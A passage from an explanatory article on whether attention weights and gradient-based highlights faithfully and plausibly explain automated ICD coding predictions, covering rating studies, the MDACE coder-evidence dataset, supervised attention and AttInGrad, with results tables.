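| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
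| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's title | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The second method is a title search like the one imagined earlier for the metformin sentence, and it is unconnected to any prediction. It still did about as well as attention in this test, since a difference of two snippets, judged by one person, means little. The physician's approval is therefore evidence that a snippet is plausible, but not that it drove the prediction.

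The comparison favored the title search, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the roughly 12 percent of note-code pairs for which it finds nothing. A blank can still be useful to a coder, though, because it is a sign that the record may not mention the diagnosis in the usual words. Title matching can also pick up a word used in a different context. For systolic heart failure, it returned a passage saying that the systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery was normal. CAML's snippet for that code, about a leaking heart valve, didn't satisfy the physician either.

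The study by Kim and colleagues, at the health software company AKASA, was much larger. They used a transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, and calculated the attention weights by comparing the text with each code's title. Six certified professional coders and two people with no coding experience judged snippets for 3,813 predicted codes. For each code, they saw one snippet chosen by attention and one chosen by a simplified copy of the model, ordered so that the raters couldn't tell which was which.

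| Rating of the attention snippets | Professional coders | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Highly informative | 1,283 | 1,652 |
| Informative | 1,094 | 1,389 |
| Irrelevant | 1,436 | 772 |
| At least informative | 62.3% | 79.8% |

The coders judged more than a third of the snippets irrelevant. The lay raters were more generous, and the two groups often preferred different snippets. Of the snippets that either group rated "highly informative", both groups gave that rating to 39.2 percent, or roughly 830. The coders gave a lower rating to about half of the snippets that the lay raters put in that category. Studies that use students or crowd workers to judge medical highlights will probably report better results than they would with coders.

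The standard for "informative" was low, since a snippet only had to relate to the code's description. A coder also needs to know, for instance, whether a provider made the diagnosis and whether it still applied during this stay. The raters saw only the codes that both versions of the model had predicted, which may have been the easier ones. Kim and colleagues point out that they did not test the snippets in a coder's actual workflow or measure speed and accuracy. Ratings like these were the best check available at the time, because the first public dataset with textual evidence for assigned codes, which Beckh and colleagues analysed, came later.

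Highlights can also help to explain apparent mistakes. Dong and colleagues gave an experienced clinician a selection of codes that HLAN had predicted but the hospital's coders had not assigned. In one record, the model predicted atrial fibrillation and highlighted those words in the discharge diagnosis, so the coders had probably missed the code. In another, it predicted a code for cancer that had spread to the lung but highlighted "metastatic" in "metastatic pancreatic cancer", which gives a coder good reason to reject the code. The error may have arisen because "lung" occurred alongside words for metastasis in 661 summaries in the training data, while "pancreatic" did so in only 94.

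In a third case, the model suggested unspecified neutropenia, a shortage of a type of white blood cell, and gave high weights to "calcium" and to part of the placeholder for an oncologist's name. The record did contain the word "neutropenia", but preprocessing had removed it. The suggestion was nearly right, since the assigned code was for drug-induced neutropenia, but a coder couldn't have known that from the highlights. The researchers chose these cases, and the clinician knew that each suggestion disagreed with the hospital's coding, so they don't show how often a coder without that warning would catch an error.

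### Testing the weights on clinical notes

None of these ratings measures faithfulness. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They illustrate the second point with a negative film review. The model's weights favour the word "waste", but weights favouring "was" give the same prediction. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for it.

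Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on hospital records. They used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission, death within a year, and which of 25 groups of diagnoses a patient had, and records of hip and knee operations from Massachusetts General Hospital to predict complications. They compared three types of encoder, the part of a model that turns words into vectors. These ranged in complexity from one that handled each word on its own to an LSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions.

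The first test compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in each word. Kendall's correlation measures how consistently the two put pairs of words in the same order; 1 means they always do and 0 means there is no relationship. For the diagnosis groups, the correlation was 0.24 with the LSTM, which means the two measures agreed on the order of about 62 percent of the pairs, and 0.89 with the simplest encoder, which means they agreed on nearly 95 percent. Across all the tasks, the LSTM's correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.49.

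For the second test, Jain and colleagues shuffled each record's weights among its words 100 times, without changing the rest of the model, and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while keeping the prediction within a small margin of the original. With all three encoders, most predictions hardly changed. In one example, the adversarial weights changed the output from 0.694 to 0.699.

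They then took weights from a logistic regression that ignores word order and put them into the trained LSTM. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.81 for the diagnosis groups and from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, but rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. An LSTM trained without attention did worse still on the diagnosis groups, scoring 0.78. The models benefited from weighting the words in some way, but quite different weightings could also work.

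Jain and colleagues conclude that nobody should say a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words. Their evidence is close to medical coding but doesn't cover it fully, because the models they tested produced one set of weights per record, shared by all 25 diagnosis groups, whereas CAML and HLAN produce a set for each code. In 2026, researchers ran removal tests on CAML and two later label-wise models, LAAT and PLM-ICD.

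### Why different weights can give the same prediction

CAML's formulas show how this can happen. The score for a code is a weighted average of the products β · hₙ, plus the offset. Each product is the score the code would get if that position had all the weight. Suppose a record has just two sentences that matter for the diabetes code, with one vector each and no offset. The metformin sentence has a product of 2.0 and the insulin sentence has 1.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1,

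score = 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.99, and the probability is 0.880.

With the weights swapped,

score = 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.91, and the probability is 0.871.

The system would suggest the code either way, but the key sentence would change from the metformin sentence to "Insulin started". If the insulin sentence had a product of −1.0 instead, the swap would cut the probability from 0.846 to 0.332. So the effect of changing the weights depends on how different the vectors are, which a highlight doesn't show.

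Attention weights also don't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the code's probability, because they are never negative. For example, if one sentence has a weight of 0.6 and a product of −0.5, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a product of 3.0, the score is 0.9 and the probability is 0.71, so the system suggests the code. It then highlights the first sentence because its weight is higher, even though that sentence lowered the probability.

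The vectors an LSTM produces for a text tend to be similar. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) measured how closely these vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. Average similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, far above the values for vectors with random directions. They suggest this is one reason why even shuffled attention weights give almost the same weighted average of the vectors. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes their two remedies. One builds the model so that the vectors are forced apart. The other penalises similarity during training, and it also produced shorter rationales.

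The vectors are similar partly because the encoder mixes context. When an LSTM reads "No evidence of pneumonia", its vector for "pneumonia" also contains information about "no evidence of", and the backward pass adds information from the words that follow. This helps prediction because the model can account for the negation. But a high weight on a position then doesn't show that the word there mattered. The model could put a high weight on "started" because that word's vector contains information about insulin.

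This also helps explain the correlations with gradients. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients. If the encoder also handles each word separately, a change in one word can affect the prediction only through that word's own vector, and the effect is multiplied by that word's attention weight, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. In an LSTM, the same change spreads to the vectors of other words and reaches the prediction through their weights as well. The low correlation of 0.24 is therefore what one would expect if information had moved between positions, and it doesn't by itself show that the weights are meaningless.

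How far information can travel depends on the model. In CAML, a weight covers a window of ten words, so the relevant text must be close by. In HLAN, a word's weight can reflect information from anywhere in the sentence or chunk. In one record, HLAN suggested a code for primary pulmonary hypertension and gave "lipids" more weight than "htn" (hypertension), which appeared two words earlier. The vector for "lipids" may well have contained information about hypertension. HLAN's second recurrent network also passes information between sentences, so a sentence can have the top weight partly because of the sentences around it. In the transformer that Kim and colleagues used, any position can contain information from anywhere in the text the model receives.

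### The reply: attention is not not explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) answered Jain and Wallace within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Sarah Wiegreffe had also helped develop CAML. She and Pinter accept the results on gradients but have two objections to the altered weights. First, the components that compute a model's attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights by hand produces a different model. Second, attention may provide one of several explanations, so finding another doesn't make it false. They add that Jain and Wallace had a great deal of freedom, since they could search for new weights separately for every text, and a typical film review has 179 weights to adjust.

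Wiegreffe and Pinter ran tests on the same data. Two of the tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries to predict whether a patient has the ICD-9 code for diabetes and whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic. The researchers first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. They dropped two collections of news texts because the score hardly changed, and attention can't explain much about a model that performs equally well with uniform weights.

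Next they took the attention weights from the trained LSTM and used them in a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model.

| Weights given to the simple model | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
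| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On both tasks, the LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple model learned for itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter.

The adversarial model in the last row was their answer to the objection about altered weights. Rather than change the weights of a finished model, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new one. They rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions and for having different attention weights, with a setting λ that controls how much the difference counts:

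loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

On the diabetes task they found a model with the same F1 as the original, 0.775, and predicted probabilities that differed from the original's by only 0.015 on average. The distance between the two models' attention weights was 0.409, out of a maximum of 0.693, which would mean no overlap. So a weaker form of the original claim still holds. A hospital could have two models that make practically the same diabetes predictions but highlight substantially different words.

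Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the simple model's poor result with the adversarial weights, 0.503 for diabetes, as a sign that those weights are worse explanations. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the weights came from an adversary that had moved further from the original model, and whose own F1 was down to 0.690, rather than from the one that matched the original's predictions. For anaemia, the adversarial weights were as useful as the original ones, although there the adversary had moved less far.

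Among patients who had the diabetes code, the adversary could not move its weights far without changing the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter expected this, because such records tend to contain a few telling words and little else that a model could use. This is the most relevant result for coding, because software shows a key sentence when it suggests a code, so coders would mostly see cases like these. Among patients without the code, the weights varied a lot even between models that differed only in their random starting values.

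If a system highlights "Known type 2 diabetes, on metformin" because it has the most attention, Jain and Wallace's work means that the sentence shouldn't be presented to the coder as the reason for suggesting E11.9. The model might have produced the same probability with the weight on another sentence. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results make the sentence a sensible place to look first, since trained weights tend to favour words that help predict the code. Jain and Wallace also deleted words one at a time, and on the diabetes task the resulting changes in the prediction had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the attention weights. Neither paper tested deleting whole sentences, so neither shows what the model would predict without this one. Neither asked readers to judge the explanations, although Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that people have to judge whether a justification is plausible, as opposed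 to faithful, and cite the physician's ratings of CAML as an example.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) questions the adversarial training too, arguing that it makes the search too narrow. The new model must reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar weights. An equally accurate model that made different mistakes might have very different weights. The paper also notes that a large distance between two sets of weights is hard to interpret if nobody knows which words are good evidence. The second model may be using other valid evidence, such as the discharge diagnosis instead of the medical history. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another,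 and could not produce clearly different weights. How easily the weights can change without affecting the prediction therefore depends on the task, and in coding it probably depends on the code and on how often the record repeats the evidence.

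## What professional coders mark as evidence, and how models compare

Kim and colleagues needed eight people to judge one model's snippets, and would have needed a new round of ratings for each additional model. If professional coders mark the evidence in a set of records once, researchers can compare any number of methods against those marks. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, built such a reference from MIMIC-III records. It links each code to one or more evidence spans, which are continuous stretches of text that a coder marked as supporting the code. Cheng and colleagues call it the first public dataset of code evidence, which is true for English hospital records. Miranda-Escalada, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of automatic clinical coding*, had already released CodiEsp, a set of 1,000 Spanish case reports in which professional coders marked the text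 behind each code.

### Enough evidence, or all of it

Two teams of two coders worked on MDACE. One team coded 302 inpatient charts for the hospital's bill. The other coded 52 of the same charts for professional fees, which pay providers for their own work.

Coders usually stop searching once they have enough to support a code. The inpatient team worked that way and marked 3,936 spans, or about 13 spans for 11 codes per chart. Cheng and colleagues asked the professional-fee team to mark all the evidence, and they marked 5,563 spans, or about 107 spans for 31 codes per chart. The extra work is why they finished so few charts. In both sets the average span is about two tokens long, the length of "aortic stenosis".

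Beckh and colleagues compared the evidence that the inpatient and professional-fee teams marked on notes both had coded. The teams gave a note the same code in 331 cases. The inpatient evidence was a strict subset of the professional-fee evidence in only 55 of them, though one would expect the professional-fee marks to include the inpatient ones and add to them. Identical marks don't count as a strict subset, so the real overlap may be larger. But Cheng and colleagues also concede that, with so many notes, the professional-fee coders may have marked most of the evidence rather than all of it.

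The coders could see the hospital's original ICD-9 codes but coded from scratch in ICD-10, and software then translated their codes into ICD-9. The inpatient team confirmed only 45 percent of the original codes. More than 37 percent of the stays had no operative note, which left many procedure codes without support, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that coding standards had also changed. Models trained on the original codes therefore look worse on MDACE. Li and colleagues report that the share of correct codes among PLM-ICD's top eight falls from 78 to 55 percent.

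### How far the coders agreed

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before the main work began, the two coders on each team separately marked the same three charts. Alpha was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the professional-fee team. The coders then reviewed each other's marks, and a supervisor decided the cases they could not settle. After this review, alpha was 0.97 and 0.96, respectively.

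Much of the early disagreement was about where in the record to mark the evidence. For I46.9, cardiac arrest, one coder marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a physician's consultation note, and both were correct. Coders also differed over whether to assign codes for symptoms and external causes of injury, which are not essential for billing. An inexperienced professional-fee coder chose a wrong code for a traumatic nerve palsy.

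The high figures show that coders can accept each other's evidence after discussing it. Two coders working alone would often mark different words, which limits how well a model can score. For example, a model that returned "cardiac arrest" where the reference has "Asystole" would get no credit, although a coder would accept it.

The CodiEsp coders also agreed less on evidence than on codes. After several rounds of refining their guidelines, they agreed on 88.6 percent of diagnosis codes and 80.5 percent of the supporting text. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with the alphas.

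### Four scores for one highlight

Cheng and colleagues compare models with coders in four ways. Suppose the invented record also ends with the line "Discharge diagnosis: type 2 diabetes." An inpatient coder marks only the "type 2 diabetes" in sentence 1. A model returns "diabetes" from sentence 1 and "type 2 diabetes" from the last line. Precision is the share of the model's evidence that matches the coder's, recall is the share of the coder's evidence that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

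| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token match | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.29 |
| Exact span match | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Position-independent token match | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Position-independent exact span match | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.67 |

Token matching compares the texts word by word at each position, so the model gets credit only for "diabetes" in sentence 1. An exact span match requires the model to mark the coder's whole phrase in the same place. The position-independent versions compare the words regardless of where they appear.

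Ignoring position when scoring compensates for evidence that the inpatient coders had no reason to mark, but it can also reward the wrong evidence. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which can mean heart rate in one place and hour in another. Negation could do more harm, because if a coder marks "pneumonia" in the discharge diagnosis, a model gets full credit for returning the same word from an earlier X-ray report that reads "No evidence of pneumonia".

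### Training attention on the coders' marks

The baseline experiments used EffectiveCAN, a convolutional model from 2021 with label-wise attention. In its ordinary form the model learns from codes alone and returns every token whose attention weight exceeds a threshold. Cheng and colleagues call this unsupervised attention. For supervised attention they added a penalty during training:

loss = coding error + λ × divergence between the attention weights and the coder's marks

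The divergence is zero when the weights match the marks exactly. If a coder marks "type 2 diabetes", a natural target is a third of the weight on each word. With the coder's marks as the reference, weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50 on the three words give a divergence of 1.13, while weights of 0.30 on each give 0.11. The penalty therefore pushes the model to spread weight across the whole phrase instead of concentrating it on the most informative word.

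They also tried tagging, in which an extra layer classifies each token as evidence for the code or not. One version uses a linear layer, and the other uses a convolution that takes in the neighbouring tokens. The table gives F1 scores in percent on the inpatient discharge summaries, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Token | Exact span | Token, any position | Exact span, any position |
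|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised attention | 36.2 | 25.3 | 47.7 | 34.9 |
| Supervised attention | 43.0 | 27.8 | 56.8 | 39.2 |
| Linear tagging | 40.4 | 27.3 | 53.3 | 37.5 |
| Convolutional tagging | 41.9 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 35.9 |

Supervised attention scored highest on all four measures, though it trained on marked evidence from only 181 charts, alongside nearly 48,000 records that had only codes. It improved by finding more of the tokens coders had marked, with token recall rising from 33 to 46 percent while precision stayed at about 40 percent. Cheng and colleagues think the tagging layers would need more data. CAML's attention did much worse, with a token F1 of 21.4, but that figure doesn't show how widely its three runs differed.

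The penalty made the highlights more plausible and barely changed the coding itself, with a micro-F1 of 0.585 after the extra training and 0.584 without it. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether it also made the highlights more faithful. Given Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, we cannot assume that weights resembling a coder's marks show what the prediction depends on.

Scores also depend on how thoroughly the coders marked the charts. When Cheng and colleagues also gave the supervised model physicians' and radiology notes, it scored 28.1 on exact spans in the professional-fee charts and 24.5 in the inpatient charts. With position ignored, the professional-fee score was 27.7, but the inpatient score rose to 37.8, probably because the inpatient model was no longer losing credit for repeated mentions that the coders hadn't marked. These figures are rough because the model read at most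 5,000 tokens, and the average inpatient chart has over 19,000.

### One word is easier than three

Cheng and colleagues examined 50 pieces of evidence from the supervised model. When the coder had marked a single word, such as "asthma", the model returned exactly that word in 30 of 33 cases. It returned the exact phrase in 3 of the 17 cases where the coder had marked several words, though it often found part of the phrase, such as "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease" or "compartment" for "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity".

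The words a model leaves out are often the ones that determine the code, although a coder who sees "peptic" can find the rest in the surrounding line. For one acute kidney failure code, the coder marked "Acute Renal Failure", while unsupervised attention returned "renal" twice and "creatinine". It also returned "renal" twice for a chronic kidney disease code. Supervised attention returned all of "Acute Renal Failure", but for the chronic disease it returned "renal insufficiency" without "Chronic".

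The coders also left out words, marking "effusions" where Cheng and colleagues thought the evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions", and "weakness" where they thought it was "weakness in his lower extremities". The annotation tool could not join separate pieces of text into one span, so some spans contain irrelevant words and others lack a relevant one. The researchers corrected the errors they found but expect that some remain.

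Long or split evidence is also more common among codes that are hard to predict. In CodiEsp, Miranda-Escalada and colleagues looked at codes that appeared more than four times in the training or development data but were predicted correctly by fewer than a fifth of the submitted systems. Nearly 30 percent of these codes had evidence in separate pieces, compared with less than 15 percent of codes overall, and their evidence was longer on average. CodiEsp's evidence task also gave no partial credit, so a system that returned "osteoarticulares" where the coder had marked "dolores osteoarticulares" (bone and joint pain) was scored as wrong.

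### The 2025 reanalysis

Beckh and colleagues thought F1 was a poor guide to a coder's experience, since directing the coder to the right part of the record is often enough. They sorted the models' evidence into five groups. Evidence could be empty, match the coders' marks exactly, or share no words with them. It was a proximate match if it included at least one word from every span the coder marked and any extra words were no more than ten tokens away. Any other overlap counted as partial.

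One study tested two modified versions of PLM-ICD, one trained on the evidence coders had marked and one trained without it. It identified each model's evidence with AttInGrad, which multiplies attention weights by gradient-based scores. The test set was 61 discharge summaries with 586 evidence spans. In roughly 80 percent of cases, the model trained on the coders' evidence returned at least one word they had marked, but exact matches were much less common.

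Some of the remaining evidence was also reasonable. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the wording wherever the model and the coders had marked entirely different places. They judged 46 percent of these non-matches equivalent for the supervised model and 53 percent for the unsupervised one, accepting pairs such as "obesity" and "obese". These cannot simply be added to the 80 percent, because the researchers compared only the highlighted words, not the surrounding text. "Pneumonia" from a negated sentence would therefore have counted as equivalent.

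The models also returned text that the coders hadn't marked for the code, including the drugs mentioned earlier and other illnesses that often occur with the one being coded. The evidence for depressive disorder, for example, included "anxiety" as well as "depression", but anxiety is a separate diagnosis that a patient can have without being depressed. Drugs are a less clear case, since Li and colleagues' newer dataset accepts them as supporting evidence. The same highlighted drug can therefore lower a model's score on one dataset and raise it on another.

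Across 50 trained models, Beckh and colleagues found that codes for which the model returned little evidence were more likely to be codes it had missed. The length of the coders' evidence made little difference. They did not expect this result and did not establish its cause. When a model finds little in the record to support a code, it may both give the code a low probability and score few words above the threshold. When the supervised model returned no evidence, its average probability for the code was 0.002.

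The analysis covers only codes that belonged on the record. It shows that short evidence is associated with missed codes, but not whether it is also associated with wrong suggestions. Coders therefore can't use it as grounds for distrusting short highlights, especially since a coder would mark only one word for many correct codes.

### Evidence for wrong codes

Beckh and colleagues point out a more general problem with these evaluations. The supervised model gave only 374 of the 586 cases a probability of at least 0.5. It would not have suggested the codes in the other 212, so a coder using the system would never see their highlights. The evaluation also leaves out the highlights for wrongly suggested codes, which the coder would see.

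Coders mark evidence only for the codes they assign, so the dataset has no marked evidence for wrong codes. If a model assigns a pneumonia code to a patient without pneumonia, there is nothing to compare with the model's highlight. Other text collections include passages that refute a claim, and coders could mark "No evidence of pneumonia" in the same way. But for many wrong codes, the record never mentions the disease, so coders would have nothing to mark.

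Beckh and colleagues ask researchers to at least report how many wrong codes they left out. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, give that number. In their system, the language model GPT-4o makes the final choice of codes and is instructed to quote one or two passages for each. On 61 MDACE discharge summaries, it suggested 286 correct codes and 304 wrong ones. For 90.6 percent of the correct codes, at least one quotation contained the words the coders had marked. Chen and colleagues did not score the quotations for the wrong codes because they had no reference evidence for those codes. The 90.6 percent therefore describes fewer than half of the suggestions a coder would have to check.

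The highlight matters most for those unscored suggestions. If a code is wrong, a convincing highlight can lead the coder to accept it and put a false diagnosis on the claim, whereas a poor highlight for a correct code means some extra time searching the record. Farkas and Szarvas (2008), in *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, noted that a US hospital lost the revenue from a code it missed, while an unjustified code brought a penalty of three times what it had earned and a risk of prosecution for fraud.

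Evidence also saves time largely by letting coders read less. In the evaluation of *MKE-Coder* (2025), a system for Chinese records, coders rated the evidence it returned. The top rating, "fully supported", meant that a coder could trust the code without reviewing the entire record. Skipping that review is safe only if wrong codes rarely come with equally convincing evidence, and agreement with coders on correct codes can't establish this.

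Suppose two systems each suggest seven correct codes, using exactly the words the coders marked as evidence, and both wrongly add a code for pneumonia. One shows the coder "No evidence of pneumonia", and the coder rejects the code at once. The other shows only "pneumonia", which looks like support for the code. The two systems would tie if their evidence were scored only on the correct codes.

In CodiEsp, by contrast, a system had to get both the code and its supporting text right, so every wrong code lowered its precision. The best systems reached an F1 of 0.611. This score penalizes wrong codes, but it doesn't distinguish highlights that help a reader notice the error from highlights that make it harder to notice.

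To make that distinction, coders would have to review wrong suggestions with their highlights and say whether they would have accepted them. They would probably find that some of the suggestions were right after all, like HLAN's atrial fibrillation code. They would also find wrong codes with relevant passages. In *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records*, a pilot study on Italian text, an expert panel reviewed suggested codes that came with a quotation. One code the panel classed as incorrect came with "discopatia L5-S1", a disc problem in the lower back. A reviewer who only checked that the quotation named a real problem would have accepted the code. The panel sorted the errors by severity but did not rate how misleading the quotations were.

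### What a two-word span leaves out

Clinical software has long had to deal with words that change the meaning of a diagnosis. *ContextD*, a paper on Dutch records, describes ConText, an algorithm that determines whether a note negates a condition, whether the condition is recent, and whether it belongs to the patient or someone else. ConText searches the sentence for cue words before the condition, as in "no signs of viral infection", or after it, as in "viral infection is ruled out". By default, a cue applies through the end of the sentence, or back to the beginning if it follows the condition. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* adds certainty to these attributes, since a note can mention a condition only as a possibility.

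A two-word span usually contains the condition but not the cue. The table assumes an outpatient note and uses CMS and NCHS rules.

| Span | Full sentence | What the coder does |
|---|---|---|
| "pulmonary embolism" | "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan." | Assigns no code for embolism |
| "breast cancer" | "Mother had breast cancer at 52." | Uses a family history code, if the history affects care |
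| "breast cancer" | "Breast cancer removed in 2011, no treatment since, no recurrence." | Uses a personal history code, if the history affects care |
| "heart failure" | "Suspected heart failure, echo next week." | Codes the symptoms instead |

The embolism sentence comes from *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025), where it illustrates a typical mistake in which the language model ClinicalBERT assigns the embolism code despite the negation. The other three sentences are invented. Each span on its own looks like sound evidence for a current disease, but the full sentence shows that the disease code would be wrong.

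Sometimes the span a coder marks is hard to understand without its sentence. Beckh and colleagues found a code for past nicotine dependence whose only marked evidence was "in the distant past", which in the note referred to seven years of smoking. Beckh and colleagues suggest that the coder may have meant to link the span to another one, or marked too little.

The matching measures nevertheless favour short spans. If a coder marks two words in a sentence of 20 and a system returns the whole sentence, its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.10, for a token F1 of 0.18. A system that returns only the two words scores 1. Developers who tune a system to this measure will therefore cut context that a coder needs. The proximate match is less strict because it allows extra words within ten tokens of the coder's. A simple solution for display is to show the whole sentence and highlight the span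 inside it. Beckh and colleagues, whose models sometimes returned fragments such as "pirin" from "aspirin", similarly advise developers to highlight entire words.

A full sentence can still leave out context that a coder needs. Under the heading "Family history", an entry may contain only the words "Breast cancer". CMS and NCHS tell coders to review the entire record, partly because diagnoses change during a stay. A physician may write "Pneumonia, starting antibiotics" on Monday and rule it out on Thursday. Monday's sentence contains no negation, date or mention of a family member, and a system that returns only that sentence gives the coder no sign that a later note contradicts it.

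## Highlights computed from gradients or from a simpler copy of the model

Training attention on coders' marks makes the highlights more plausible, but marked records are expensive, and each version of each code system needs its own set. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) tried to produce equally good highlights without training the model on such marks. They combined attention weights with gradients and tested the highlights for both faithfulness and plausibility.

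### How AttInGrad scores a token

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient is the rate at which the model's output for a code changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and takes the length of the resulting vector:

Input×Gradientⱼₙ = ‖xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂xₙ‖

Here xₙ is the embedding of token n, fⱼ is the output for code j, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. AttInGrad multiplies this length by the token's attention weight for the code:

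AttInGradⱼₙ = αⱼₙ × ‖xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂xₙ‖

In an invented example, the text is "diabetes, insulin", the code is type 2 diabetes, and each embedding has only two numbers.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Products | Input×Gradient | Attention | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | (1, 2) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| comma | (1, 1) | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
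| insulin | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Attention ranks the comma first and Input×Gradient ranks "insulin" first. AttInGrad, the product of the two scores, ranks "diabetes" first because that word scores fairly high on both. Edin and colleagues chose the product after noticing that attention and Input×Gradient often ranked different tokens as most important but rarely failed in the same places. The case for using the product depends on how well it performs, because it has no meaning of its own, as a share of the probability would.

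Like attention weights, these scores don't show whether a word raised or lowered the output, because taking the length discards the sign. If the products for "insulin" were (−0.6, −0.8), its score would still be 1.0, even though the word would lower the output. In "No evidence of pneumonia", "No" could get a high score for the pneumonia code because it counts against that code.

Gradients are much faster to compute than LIME explanations. LIME took about 45 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to explain the predictions for one record. Edin and colleagues therefore tried it on only one trained model, where its token F1 against the coders' marks was 36.1 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for AttInGrad.

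### Training the model to withstand small changes

Edin and colleagues also tried three ways of training a coding model to withstand small changes in its input. Neural networks often rely on fragile patterns, so a change too small to affect a person's judgement can alter a prediction. A robust model, one that withstands such changes, should depend less on irrelevant words and so highlight fewer of them. Studies of image recognition had found that robust models gave more plausible explanations.

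Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss for large gradients:

loss = coding error + λ × size of the error's gradient with respect to the embeddings

The penalty favors models whose error hardly changes when the embeddings change. Projected gradient descent adds noise to the embeddings, adjusts it to make the coding error as large as possible within a strict limit on the noise's size, and trains the model on both the clean and the noisy versions.

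Token masking starts from two copies of a trained model. For each batch of records, it looks for a small set of tokens that preserves the first copy's predictions, and hides the rest, about 90 percent of the text. It then trains that copy to give the same output with and without the hidden tokens, while keeping it close to the second copy, which doesn't change.

Every version of the model assigned codes about equally well, with a micro-F1 between 0.675 and 0.681 on the 61 test summaries from MDACE, the dataset with coders' marks.

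### How the highlights scored

The comparison used a modified PLM-ICD. Each version was trained ten times from different random starting values, and the table gives the averages. In the supervised version, attention was trained on coders' marks, as Cheng and colleagues had done. A highlight is empty when no token scores above the threshold.

| Model and highlighting method | Token F1 (%) | Empty (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
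|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, attention | 36.6 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Standard, Input×Gradient | 31.6 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Standard, AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Token masking, AttInGrad | 41.9 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Supervised, attention | 42.2 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Supervised, AttInGrad | 43.0 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

AttInGrad with token masking matched the supervised model's attention on F1 and left far fewer codes without a highlight. Nearly all of the improvement came from AttInGrad, which raised the standard model's F1 by 4.9 points. Token masking added another 0.4, but the score varied by more than three points between runs. On a larger set of 242 records, token masking and input gradient regularisation each added 0.7 points. Projected gradient descent did slightly worse than standard training on the smaller set.

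Edin and colleagues tested whether robust models rely on fewer words by checking whether the attribution scores were concentrated on fewer tokens. They found practically no difference, but they acknowledge that the test is inconclusive because other differences between the models could hide the effect.

Training on coders' marks raised the F1 of attention highlights from 36.6 to 42.2, but that of Input×Gradient highlights only from 31.6 to 32.0. If the model had learned to use better evidence, the Input×Gradient highlights should have improved more. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mostly corrects faults in attention as an explanation and does little to change what the model bases its predictions on.

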